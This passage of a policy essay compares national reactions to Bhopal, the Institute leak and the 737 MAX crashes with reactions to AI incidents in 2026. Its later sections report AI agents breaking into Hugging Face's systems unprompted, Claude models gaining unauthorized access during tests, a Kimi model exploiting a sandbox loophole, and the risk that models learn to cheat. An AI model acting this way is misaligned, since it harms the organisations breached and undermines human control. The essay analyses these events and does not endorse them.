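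The main rival explanation, which India's official scientific report accepted, is that workers washing out a filter failed to seal off the pipe. The water would have had to rise seven meters and travel through about 150 meters of pipe to reach the tank. Consultants for Union Carbide, most prominently Kalelkar (1988) in *Investigation of Large-Magnitude Incidents*, argued that this was impossible because the water had too little pressure, closed valves blocked its way, and the pipe was dry when investigators drilled into its lowest point two months later. They also pointed out that a pressure gauge was missing from the tank, where someone might have attached a hose, and that there were signs staff had altered the log sheets.

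Macleod finds this evidence circumstantial. The heat and pressure of the runaway reaction could have cleared the pipe, and nobody knows which valves were open that night. Everyone on the shift strongly disputed the theory. She writes that water and other contaminants may instead have seeped in over several weeks, or that a worker trying to pressurize the tank with nitrogen may have connected a water hose by mistake. The company thought such a mistake unlikely because the pipes were labeled and color-coded and had fittings of different sizes, but Macleod points out that about 150,000 British drivers a year put the wrong fuel in their cars.

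The head of the Indian investigation, Srinivas Varadarajan, also objected that the safety manuals his team found at the plant did not mention the danger of water reacting with stored MIC. He asked why a saboteur would know more about that danger than the company's own engineers.

The sabotage claim remains unsettled, and a defense lawyer was still making it in a Bhopal court in 2016. Sabotage would explain how the water got in, but not why the refrigeration was off or the flare disconnected. The JPT article makes the same point about the safeguards, even though it accepts the sabotage theory. The theory also did little to reassure people in West Virginia, because the plant at Institute had hoses and employees with grievances too, and they still had to rely on its refrigeration, scrubber and flare.

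In India those same differences counted against the company. According to the Los Angeles Times, the Indian government hoped to prove that Union Carbide had taken "major design shortcuts" at Bhopal by leaving out safety features it had installed at Institute. Browning's praise of Institute therefore helped the Indian government's lawyers. Anderson avoided this problem by blaming the Bhopal plant's American-trained Indian staff for lax supervision, which attributed the difference to conduct rather than equipment.

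### August 1985

Union Carbide spent about $5 million on safety improvements and restarted the MIC unit in May 1985. It also began making aldicarb, a pesticide ingredient, at Institute. This was a sensible way to stop shipping MIC to Georgia, but it added another hazardous process to the plant.

According to Coppock in *Communicating Corporate Disaster*, the accident on 11 August began with a tank that operators thought was empty. The tank was an old reactor they had been using to store aldicarb oxime, one of the raw materials, dissolved in a solvent. Steam was heating it without their knowledge and boiled off much of the solvent, which raised the concentration of oxime from 38 to 81 percent. On 7 August they pumped the tank out, but about 500 gallons stayed at the bottom, where the level gauges could not detect it. The steam stayed on. A control room computer could have shown them the temperature,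 but they had no reason to check a tank they thought was empty. On the morning of 11 August the oxime reached about 300°F and began to decompose, giving off still more heat, and the pressure burst a safety valve.

About 3,800 pounds of material escaped. Of the 134 people treated in emergency rooms, 28 were hospitalized, including six employees. The shift supervisor ran a computer program to predict where the cloud would go, but he didn't know what the cloud contained and entered MIC. The program predicted that the cloud would stay inside the plant, so the company did not suggest an evacuation in its first message to the county. The cloud drifted into a residential area and across the river to a shopping center. The plant's doctor told hospitals that the oxime was a very minor irritant, although the company had put it in the most toxic of its four categories.

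Company spokesmen repeated, correctly, that no MIC had escaped. Browning had promised only that a disaster like Bhopal's would not happen, and this leak was far smaller and killed nobody. The company also said that the scrubber and flare had neutralized much of the material. If so, working equipment did make a difference. But people living beside a chemical plant are afraid of any poisonous cloud that arrives without warning. The company had shown that one route to such a cloud was closed, but this cloud came from a stored chemical that overheated while nobody was watching its temperature, which was a familiar kind of accident.

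OSHA returned in September for a much broader inspection. In April 1986 it alleged 221 violations at Institute and proposed a record penalty of $1,377,700. The labor secretary, William Brock, spoke of "complacency" and "willful disregard for health and safety" (Brock, 1986, *Statement by the U.S. Department of Labor Secretary William E. Brock*). The plant had required workers without respirators to find leaks of phosgene, a deadly gas, by sniffing the air.

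The headline figure exaggerates the danger, because 129 of the 130 instances that OSHA called willful concerned injury and illness records. The penalty was later reduced to $242,610, according to a public display of OSHA's data. The agency had settled for $4,400 over the leak itself. The inspectors looked at different parts of the plant in 1985 and 1986, so their findings do not directly contradict each other. But they also found poor leak detection and out-of-date lists for testing safety valves, although the plant's owner had cited its safety systems as the reason not to worry.

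In October 1986 Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act (EPCRA), which requires local authorities to plan for chemical emergencies and companies to report the hazardous chemicals they store and release. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *What is EPCRA?* traces the law to the concerns that Bhopal raised. The Institute leak gave those concerns an American example, though nobody can say whether the law would have passed without the leak. The law addressed problems that both accidents had exposed, whatever their chemical causes. Varadarajan thought that most of the casualties at Bhopal could have been avoided if residents had known to cover their faces with wet cloths, and at Institute the hospitals had depended on what the company chose to tell them.

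An accident at home did not turn everybody against the company. Coppock cites interviews and a survey showing that most people in the surrounding valley, where the chemical industry was a major employer, still thought well of it. Many blamed the national press for exaggerating. The angriest residents seem to have been those in Institute itself, a mostly Black community that lived with the risk from a plant that had not hired Black workers until a few years earlier.

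### Two crashes of the same aircraft

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Both aircraft were new 737 MAXs and crashed within minutes of takeoff.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted farther forward, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS to compensate. If a sensor showed that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On both flights that sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the Lion Air crew had no way of knowing it existed.

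After the Indonesian crash, it was easy to suspect the airline because the European Union had banned Lion Air from its airspace for years over safety concerns. Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) warned airlines within days about false sensor readings but let the aircraft keep flying. Ethiopian Airlines had a better reputation, and its pilots had received the warning.

Nine days after the second crash, Sam Graves, a pilot and the senior Republican on the House transportation committee, said he still thought foreign pilots deserved as much scrutiny as the aircraft (*'Why didn’t they … fly the airplane?'*, from AOPA, an American pilots' association). At the end of March the committee's Democratic leaders joined him in asking for a federal inquiry into how pilots are trained abroad. In May he told a hearing that "Pilots trained in the United States would have successfully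 been able to handle" both emergencies (Gates, *Was pilot error a factor in the Boeing 737 Max crashes?*). Tewolde GebreMariam, the head of Ethiopian Airlines, called him "seriously misinformed" (*Ethiopian Airlines rejects 'pilot error' claim in US*, 2019).

According to the trade site AirInsight, Graves's argument resembled a report that two American pilots had written for an investor with a large holding in Boeing. Graves denied taking his talking points from it. The report isn't wrong just because it was written for a Boeing investor.

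Regulators abroad did not wait to find out how good the pilots were. They grounded the MAX in this order:

- 11 March: China, followed by Indonesia.
- 12 March: Singapore, Australia, Malaysia and Britain, among others, and by the evening the European Union and India.
- 13 March: Canada, and a few hours later the United States.

China's regulator said it had grounded the aircraft because two newly delivered planes of the same model had crashed soon after takeoff. China was in a trade dispute with the United States at the time, which may have made the decision easier, but Britain and Australia had no such dispute. On 12 March the FAA's acting head still said he saw no basis for a grounding. The next day he cited satellite data and crash-site evidence suggesting that the two flights had behaved alike.

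### What investigators said about the pilots

Graves was partly right. Indonesia's final report, published in October 2019, lists nine contributing factors. Most concern the design and approval of MCAS, including its reliance on one sensor and Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would react. But the report also criticizes the Lion Air crew's flying, use of checklists and communication with each other, and says the same weaknesses had shown up in training. The day before the crash, another crew had the same fault in the same aircraft and landed safely, with help from a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit. That crew did not fully report the problem, and the airline sent the aircraft out again. The faulty sensor was secondhand, and a repair shop in Florida had miscalibrated it.

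Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS in their final report in December 2022. American and French investigators agreed that MCAS had forced the nose down but objected that the report contained too little about the crew. The pilots had flipped the switches that cut off MCAS, as Boeing advised, but had left the engines at takeoff power. The aircraft was soon going so fast that they could hardly turn the hand wheel that moves the tail. The Americans thought a crew that properly followed the existing procedures could have recovered. The French objection is especially telling because France, home of Boeing's main competitor, Airbus, had no reason to protect Boeing.

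Two simulator sessions that recreated the flights contradicted Graves's claim that better-trained pilots would have escaped, according to InsuranceNewsNet's copy of the Gates article. Even a real advantage in training would only have lowered the risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after a sensor failure American crews would save the aircraft nine times in ten and foreign crews five times in ten. American passengers would face a fifth of the danger, but one sensor failure in ten would still kill everyone on board.

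By October 2019 Boeing had moved to a redemption defense. Its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, told senators that "we got some things wrong" (Koenig 2019, *Boeing CEO Mullenburg*) and described the changes the company was making to the aircraft. Fortune (2019) reported that at a House hearing the next day, Graves said he was not absolving Boeing but still partly blamed foreign pilots.

### Why a foreign crash usually counts

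*The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017) explains why the aviation industry normally finds it hard to disown a foreign crash. Regulators require proof that each critical system on an airliner will fail less than once in a billion hours of flight. A test to show that would have to run for more than 114,000 years. Officially, engineers get around this by testing parts and multiplying probabilities, as nuclear analysts do, but Downer argues that the predictions are accurate because of experience. New airliners differ only slightly from old ones, thousands of them fly almost constantly, and investigators study each crash for flaws that the tests missed. In effect, the regulator looks up how the last model performed and checks that the changes have not made it worse.

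All this depends on treating crashes as relevant wherever they happen. A manufacturer that ignored every foreign accident would discard much of the data behind its safety claims. Reactors are few and differ from one another, so a nuclear expert can nearly always find a technical reason why the one that failed was special.

Downer's example of an airliner without this protection is Concorde, a supersonic jet unlike anything else in service. It had one fatal crash in 27 years, but it made only about 50,000 flights, while the Boeing 737 made some 232 million over the same period. On that record, Concorde was at least ten times less reliable than ordinary airliners.

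Downer wrote before the MAX crashes, which fit his theory rather uncomfortably. The MAX looked like the safest kind of new airliner because it was a revision of a design with fifty years of service. Boeing had promoted it as so similar to earlier 737s that their pilots needed no simulator training. The similarity was real, but it also reassured people about MCAS, which was new and not part of that experience.

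American airlines flew the same model, so Graves could not argue that the foreign aircraft were different, as Western officials had done with the RBMK reactor. He could only point to differences in the pilots, their training and the airlines.

International rules also make a crash harder to disown. Under an annex to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs civil aviation, the country where an aircraft crashes leads the investigation, and the countries that designed, built, registered and operated it can take part. The stated purpose is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. Countries that take part can comment on the draft report and ask for any comments the lead country does not accept to appear with the final version. The Americans complained that Ethiopia had not included their comments properly, and published them separately. The two accounts differ, but anyone can now read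 both and see that they agree about MCAS.

Bhopal never had an investigation like that. Indian scientists worked for a government that was suing Union Carbide, and the consultants worked for the company. Macleod thinks it is now too late to be sure how the water got into the tank.

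## How have countries explained AI incidents abroad so far?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models for developers to share. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to.

China was now in roughly the same position as the West after Chernobyl. A rival's technology had failed in public, Chinese companies were building agents too, and Chinese readers wanted to know whether to worry. State news outlets mostly contrasted American AI with Chinese AI, while several engineers and the science ministry's newspaper treated the break-in as a problem with agents in general.

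They had better information than Western officials had in 1986. On 26 August, about six weeks after the break-in, OpenAI published a technical report, and the safety research groups METR and Redwood Research published an independent one. Chinese translations of both also appeared, according to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. After Chernobyl, Western experts waited four months for a Soviet account, and it was incomplete.

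### The helpful Chinese model

The Chinese state newspaper Global Times covered the incident on 23 July in *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026). The article concentrated on what happened after the attack. Hugging Face had wanted an AI model to help analyze its data on the break-in, but leading American models refused because their safety filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Chen Jing, of a Chinese research institute, told the newspaper that the incident had exposed structural flaws in the closed American approach to AI.

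This is a relevance defense, and it passes only the first part of the three-part test. The difference existed, since the American models refused and GLM-5.2 did not. But the break-in did not depend on that difference, because the agents would already have been inside Hugging Face even if the American models had answered every question. Openness also leaves other routes to the same harm, since someone could build an equally persistent agent on an open-weight model. Chen Jing's complaint about filters that shut out defenders was fair, but it doesn't explain why the agents attacked.

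Some headlines went further and credited the Chinese model with ending the attack. One was *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed* (Wei, 2026), an opinion article in the South China Morning Post. In the text, Wei Wei, a former correspondent for Chinese state television, claimed only that Hugging Face had relied on the model to analyze the attack, trace abnormal behavior and support its emergency response.

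ChinaTalk concluded that Hugging Face had used GLM-5.2 mostly to find out afterwards what had happened. The American podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who read both reports closely, had seen no evidence that open models did much to defend the company in real time. But Yacine Jernite, Hugging Face's head of machine learning, told CNBC that the company had used the model to contain the attack very quickly. He was in a position to know, so GLM-5.2 may have helped with containment, but the evidence doesn't support the claim that it stopped the attack. The exaggeration also appeared outside China. The Global Times reporters attributed the phrase "rein in" to Reuters, and American headlines also described the model as defending an American company.

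The Global Times article and one from Xinhua, the government's news agency, each gave readers a reason to disown the incident, but also a reason not to. Xinhua wrote that the model had "saved the day", but it also quoted Zhang Yue, a professor at Shandong University, who thought the critical question was whether people can adequately understand, verify and supervise an increasingly complex and autonomous system. That question applies to Chinese systems as much as to American ones. The Global Times article ended with a Fudan University researcher calling for China and the United States to work together on monitoring risks.

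People who saw only the hashtags learned less about what happened. On the social network Weibo, state-led accounts promoted "OpenAI lost control of its model" and "Hugging Face sought help from a Chinese model". ChinaTalk cautions that Beijing did not necessarily order this, because Chinese media know that nationalism attracts an audience.

### Engineers and the science ministry's newspaper

The science ministry's newspaper, Science and Technology Daily, reported on the incident on 29 August, drawing heavily on the two investigations. In the passages ChinaTalk translated, the newspaper described the break-in as a challenge for the whole AI industry. It asked how developers could detect such behavior in time and stop groups of agents from making it worse by working together. ChinaTalk found the language strong but neutral, and noted that the newspaper mentioned no possible policies.

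In a second article, the newspaper interviewed Huang Wenhong, a security researcher at an institute affiliated with the industry ministry. Huang expected attackers' agents to try many routes at once, around the clock, and wanted defenders to use AI against them. He also said organizations should treat every agent as a potential insider threat and restrict what it can do. This advice applies to Chinese companies running Chinese agents, so Huang was not treating the risk as only a foreign problem.

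Zhou Hongyi, a co-founder of the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, had made a similar argument in July. He worried most about the persistence of OpenAI's agents, because a human hacker may give up after several hundred failures, but an agent "only needs to never get tired". He called for firm limits on agents' running time, computing power, permissions and network access, and for stricter incident disclosure that separates confirmed facts from speculation.

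None of the four defenses fits what Huang or Zhou said. Zhou has a commercial interest in a danger that every customer shares. In mid-September, as the debate over AI risk grew, shares in several Chinese security companies rose for days. But that interest doesn't make him wrong about agents, and readers can check his point about persistence against the published reports.

Chinese experts have treated some other American failures as general problems. In the spring of 2026, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an AI chatbot had wrongly identified its cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons program. Aircraft were already in the air when someone found the mistake, according to a CNN report summarized in Global Times' *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*. Shen Yi, a professor at Fudan University, mentioned Washington's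 "strategic anxiety", but he wanted the two countries to set up ways of keeping technical failures from turning into security crises. Tian Feng, who used to head a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, said that large AI models remain prone to hallucination, the confident production of false statements. He recommended the old rule of checking intelligence against several sources.

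In November, computer failures in the United States disrupted Microsoft's email, air traffic control, JPMorgan Chase's banking and Apple's stores within six days. These were not AI incidents in the same sense. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said they resulted from organizations patching and upgrading old systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026). The Chinese experts interviewed by 张 (2026), in *美国6天连环宕机，关键系统为何在AI时代“一改就崩”？*, gave much the same explanation, blaming aging equipment, badly managed changes and systems too complex to test realistically. They added that AI now finds software flaws faster than companies can safely fix them. Chinese companies also have old equipment and complex systems, and one expert advised companies in general on how to make their updates safer.

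### Too far behind to be in danger

Eric Xu, rotating chairman of the Chinese technology company Huawei, suggested a different reason why China might not have such incidents. He wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the type of risk that American companies were debating. He said Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" so that they could feel the risks too. Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke criticizes the remark in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, published in The Korea Times.

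This is a relevance defense, but the difference it claims is temporary, and Xu was proposing to remove it. Unusually for a rival, Xu offered reassurance about Chinese AI on the grounds that it might be worse, while Western officials had said their reactors were better than the Soviet ones.

The difference may be smaller than he supposed. Thorbecke cites a finding by the US company Frontier Security that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, exploited a loophole in a sandbox during a cybersecurity test. A sandbox is a closed environment meant to keep a program away from other systems. She also cites a paper by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, co-written by its founder Liang Wenfeng, which warns that agents' behavior can be "untrustworthy". Exploiting a loophole in a test environment is far less serious than breaking into another company's systems, but it shows that a leading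 Chinese model could already take at least the first step toward such a break-in.

### The events of 14 September

On the weekend of 12 and 13 September, Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, called for slower AI development. He also wanted tighter curbs on Chinese developers so that the United States would keep its lead. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported the slowdown.

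On Monday, 14 September, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI. An editorial in the state-owned China Daily described the call to slow down AI as self-serving. The same day, China published an updated safety framework, written by a standards body under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. The framework says that AI is showing a tendency toward "recursive self-improvement", meaning that AI systems help to build better ones. It adds that people should watch whether the technology's speed and direction "may exceed human anticipation and control", according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*.

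The two statements are compatible. Guo was answering a proposal that would have restricted Chinese companies to protect an American lead, and someone can object to that and still think people might lose control of AI. His remark was about American executives' warnings, not an incident, so it doesn't fit any of the four defenses. It could still have had a similar effect, because a Chinese reader who is told that foreigners exaggerate the dangers of AI for their own gain may pay less attention to the next American incident.

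Global Times covered the same debate in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026). Chen listed the incidents and dangers that Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed over the previous month and treated them as signs of risks that no country could escape by winning a race. Chen also reported that on the Sunday President Trump had likened critics of AI to "very negative forces" who imagined things that would not happen. Within about a day, a Chinese spokesman and the American president had both dismissed warnings about AI, although the Chinese government was publishing its own warning.

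### What American officials say about Chinese models

After the incidents involving American AI, American officials, most prominently the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, made their own claims about Chinese models. In October attackers had tampered with the refrigeration systems of about 700 French supermarkets and some public blood banks, spoiling large amounts of food. On 12 November Bessent said at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute in Washington, that the Iranians had done it with "a Chinese model". He said Chinese models were dangerous because they lacked guardrails against misuse (Bloomberg's *Bessent ties attacks on French fridges to Chinese AI model*).

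If he was right, this was deliberate misuse rather than an accident, which makes it a different kind of event from the break-in at Hugging Face. But he explained it with a relevance defense. He attributed the danger to a Chinese shortcoming, and eight days later he told CNBC that the best protection was for American laboratories to stay ahead.

Bessent did not name the model or present technical evidence, and International Business Times' *Bessent Warns Of Dangers Of Chinese AI* (2026) noted that nobody had independently substantiated the claim. French officials blamed a cyber unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The Paris prosecutor cited as evidence internet addresses traced to Iran and the attackers' use of Persian, according to *美財長指法國超市冰箱遇駭用中國AI模型 揭「最糟糕組合」*, a report in the Chinese-language American newspaper 世界新聞網. The prosecutor said the attackers had used a web interface to start endless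 defrosting cycles and had turned off the temperature alarms. AI might have helped them find the systems or get in, but once they had access to the web interface, they would not obviously have needed AI to start the defrosting.

The claim about guardrails is partly sound. People who download an open-weight model can remove its safeguards and run it where its developer can't see what they are doing. This distinguishes open-weight models from those available only through the developer's servers, but an American open-weight model would have the same weakness.

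On CNBC, Scott Bessent said that any AI-based attack seen today originated in Chinese models (Folha de Pernambuco's *Scott Bessent diz que ataques com base em IA vêm de modelos*). Four months earlier, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic had also reported that, over eight months, it disrupted operations that tried to use its model Claude for malicious purposes, including cyberattacks. Safeguards and monitoring probably make American models harder to misuse, but attacks using them are still possible.

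China answered Bessent's accusation by pointing out, correctly, that he had published no evidence. Global Times' *US uses French supermarket cyberattacks to smear Chinese AI* quotes a professor who said that Washington was looking for a pretext to hold back Chinese AI. The Ministry of State Security had given a more useful response on 28 October, before Bessent linked the attacks to AI. It treated them as an example of a growing threat to internet-connected equipment, and told Chinese readers to use strong passwords and turn off remote access they didn't need. Iran's foreign ministry accused France of blaming outsiders for its own poor management of infrastructure (Báo Mới's *Mỹ cáo buộc mô hình AI Trung Quốc đứng sau các vụ* (2026)).

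Other American statements about Chinese AI were about theft. On 8 September the FBI and two other agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI) of "distilling" American models, or training their own models on the American models' answers. China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and distillation a common practice, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). If the agencies were right, Chinese models partly derive from American ones, which makes it harder to describe their dangers as purely Chinese. But a developer might copy a model's abilities without its safeguards, which would support Bessent.

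American opinion varied. Nearly 200 Silicon Valley companies urged the government not to cut off access to Chinese open-weight models, and Thorbecke wrote that escaping containment was not a distinctly American risk. Bessent's own message changed with his audience. Two days before his Heritage Foundation speech, he told the National Committee on US-China Relations that the two countries had to guard against shared risks.

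### When the incident is one's own

The party at fault may find it convenient to say that the danger is general. OpenAI called the break-in a warning to itself and to the world, according to Science and Technology Daily. That is the opposite of disowning, and it gave other developers a reason to check their own agents. It also spread the blame, as Gorbachev's remark about uncontrolled nuclear energy did in 1986. But OpenAI also published a detailed technical report, from which outsiders can judge how much was the company's own doing.

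Other companies have given narrower explanations. By September, Anthropic had found four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. When the company disclosed the first three in July, Anadolu Agency reported that the tests had been misconfigured. Meta and Google also attributed incidents of their own to a testing partner's misconfiguration.

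These explanations are close to compliance defenses, since they blame how people set up the test. They can be true but incomplete. A setup mistake may explain how a model that was supposed to be in a sealed environment could reach a real network, but not why it kept attacking once it got there. Union Carbide's sabotage theory about Bhopal had the same gap. Developers also give agents access to real networks on purpose, so a company that relies on this explanation needs evidence about how its models behave when nobody has made a mistake.

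Unlike China, Australia was a victim. Its government said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The government identified the attacker but did not claim that other companies' agents were any safer, so its statement is not one of the four defenses. The relevance defense would have been little use to Australian officials anyway, since the foreign technology had already caused trouble in Australia.

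### Sorting the reactions

| Speaker | Explanation | Defense |
|---|---|---|
| Chen Jing in Global Times | The closed American approach is flawed, and an open Chinese model helped | Relevance |
| Xinhua | A Chinese model saved the day, but all complex AI is hard to supervise | Partly relevance |
| Science and Technology Daily, Huang Wenhong, Zhou Hongyi | Agents are a new kind of threat | None |
| Eric Xu | Chinese AI may not be advanced enough to meet such risks | Relevance |
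| China's Foreign Ministry | American executives are fearmongering | None (not about an incident) |
| China's safety framework | AI may develop beyond human control | None |
| Scott Bessent | Chinese models lack guardrails | Relevance |
| OpenAI | The break-in is a warning to everyone | None |
| Meta and Google | A testing partner made a mistake | Compliance |
| Australia | An OpenAI agent breached a health portal | None |

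None of these speakers made an interpretive defense of somebody else's AI. The foreign experts who made one for Fukushima had similar reactors at home, but Chinese commentators had no such reason to defend OpenAI.

AI incidents so far have done little harm. Nobody died because of the break-in at Hugging Face, and it did not lead to pressure on China to shut down its AI industry. Western officials, by contrast, had reactors to protect and a frightened public to calm when they disowned Chernobyl. Zhou could discuss OpenAI's agents as an interesting technical problem partly because he had little at stake, and he might be less generous after an incident that threatened his business.

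There have also been very few cases, and most of the reactions above concern a single one. People abroad know much of the Chinese commentary through excerpts, which translators tend to choose because they are striking. State media are an imperfect guide to the government's views. Global Times can print a nationalist argument that no official has approved, whereas Guo was speaking for his ministry. The safety framework is probably the best evidence of the official Chinese view, but it covers future dangers and doesn't show what Chinese officials thought of July's incident.

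### The incident channel

In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents. Their officials had discussed the dangers of AI in Switzerland in 2024, but the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), interest revived in May 2026 because Mythos, a powerful new model from Anthropic, had alarmed both governments. They were therefore considering a channel two months before the break-in at Hugging Face.

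Bessent put the proposal, which did not cover export controls on computer chips, to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, met four days later. The White House then announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents (The News International, *US, China agree on AI ‘communication channel’ after Trump-Xi summit*, 2026) and a regular dialogue that would meet by November.

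The governments still had to decide what counts as an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The break-in at Hugging Face would have met Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's. A channel that used Chan's threshold would miss small incidents that precede serious ones.

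The information also has to come from the companies. In October, Lee and Hedlin pointed out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no federal law specifically requires American AI companies to report safety incidents to the government. The federal agency that tests AI models has a budget of $15 million a year, compared to almost $90 million for its British counterpart. China's government has much more power over its companies, but it divides the supervision of AI among several ministries and agencies instead of giving it to a single specialized body. The Leningrad accident showed that information may not reach the right people even when a government has power over an industry.

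Governments may also decline to answer. During the 2023 dispute over a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon tried to reach its Chinese counterparts on a crisis line, but they refused the call. Thorbecke recalls this episode and would rather have companies and researchers exchange safety information directly. Nuclear plant operators do something somewhat similar through the World Association of Nuclear Operators.

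On 10 November Bessent said that the two sides had agreed to set up a direct channel for alerts, and that he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, and Xinhua reported that Xi had called for the two countries to keep the technology under human control. Bessent said in an interview that the leaders had agreed that a human should always take part in decisions to launch major military operations. In the same interview he called Chinese models dangerous.

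The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. He did not explain what they would be or when negotiations would begin, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Neither he nor Bessent was reported as saying that the incident channel had opened. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

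## Would a rival's AI disaster be blamed on the rival?

An AI disaster with a hundred deaths would frighten people wherever companies use AI agents, unlike the break-in at Hugging Face. A government whose own industry sells such agents would have to explain why its citizens were safe, and the easiest way would be to blame the country where the disaster happened. That explanation might be partly true, but it would be harder to defend than the same claim about Chernobyl.

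### Why blame would come easily

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes Samm Sacks, of the research institute New America, on invoking China in American politics: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." It describes American technology companies citing the race with China when asking for looser rules and military contracts, though it acknowledges that some of them have legitimate concerns. After a Chinese AI disaster, such a company could ask Congress both to ban its Chinese competitors and not to regulate American developers, so that they stay ahead.

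Chinese officials have a different incentive, because saying after an American disaster that the same thing could happen in China would help the people who want to cut off its chips. When Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower AI development in September 2026, he also asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips" to China (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Sarah Sun, who founded an AI safety community in Shanghai, said that such remarks make warnings about AI look like a pretext for containing China, 世界新聞網 reported.

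After an AI disaster abroad, the Chinese public might well believe an official who said it could not happen in China. Lin (2026), in *China hat keine Zeit für KI-Panik*, reports that people in China regard the fear of losing control of AI as a purely American problem. According to 世界新聞網, one reason is that many Chinese people watched the Communist Party lock down whole cities during the pandemic and find it almost unthinkable that the Party could lose control of a technology.

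The country where the disaster happened would also hold the logs of what the agents did and what instructions they had. Foreigners would depend on what it disclosed, as Western experts depended on the Soviet delegation in 1986. They would know least about a model that its developer had not yet released. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before releasing them. Anthropic had its Mythos Preview model for at least six weeks before announcing it.

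Finally, any two AI systems differ in something that an official could blame. Some of these differences would serve either country.

| Difference | What a Chinese official could say | What an American official could say |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Theirs are closed, so nobody could inspect the model | Theirs are open, so nobody could withdraw the model |
| Training | They let AI build AI | They copied our models without the safeguards |
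| Regulation | They have no national registration system | Their rules are about censorship |
| Setup | A contractor misconfigured the test | A contractor misconfigured the test |

Both governments could blame the disaster on whether the model's weights were open or closed, and either could be right, because open-weight models are harder to withdraw and closed models are harder to inspect. Which government is right depends on whether the disaster depended on the model being hard to withdraw or hard to inspect.

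### Why it would be hard to sustain

AI developers constantly learn from one another, whereas Western reactor designers did not work from Soviet blueprints. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow American work so closely. They distill American models and read American research. They also buy or build some of the same training environments, which are simulated tasks where a model learns by trial and error. If an environment accidentally rewards cheating, models trained in it in both countries could learn to cheat.

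Developers share safety methods too. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, that Chinese companies expect to piggyback on American work on security and alignment (getting a system to do what its developers intend). If an American agent caused a disaster even though its developer had used those methods properly, that would be a reason to doubt every Chinese agent whose developer relied on them, even if the models had little else in common.

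The products also cross borders. Singer writes in *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire* that Alibaba's Qwen, an open-weight Chinese model, is popular with some of Silicon Valley's leading companies. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that 22 percent of research papers that used a single family of models chose Qwen, and that Chinese models made up about 60 percent of all open-weight use. Researchers' choices are only a rough guide to what hospitals or power companies run. But after a disaster involving Qwen, an American official could not claim that Americans had nothing like it, because some would have exactly the same model on their own machines.

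These ties may weaken. American developers have cracked down on distillation, and new American rules make it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad, according to Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. If Chinese developers have to find their own methods, their models may fail in their own ways, which would make it more plausible to claim that a foreign failure is irrelevant. But the difference between open and closed models may shrink. Chinese authorities have reportedly discussed restricting foreign access to some models, according to Hsu's *China’s AI Has a Winning Formula. America, Don’t Panic*.

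### An invented American disaster

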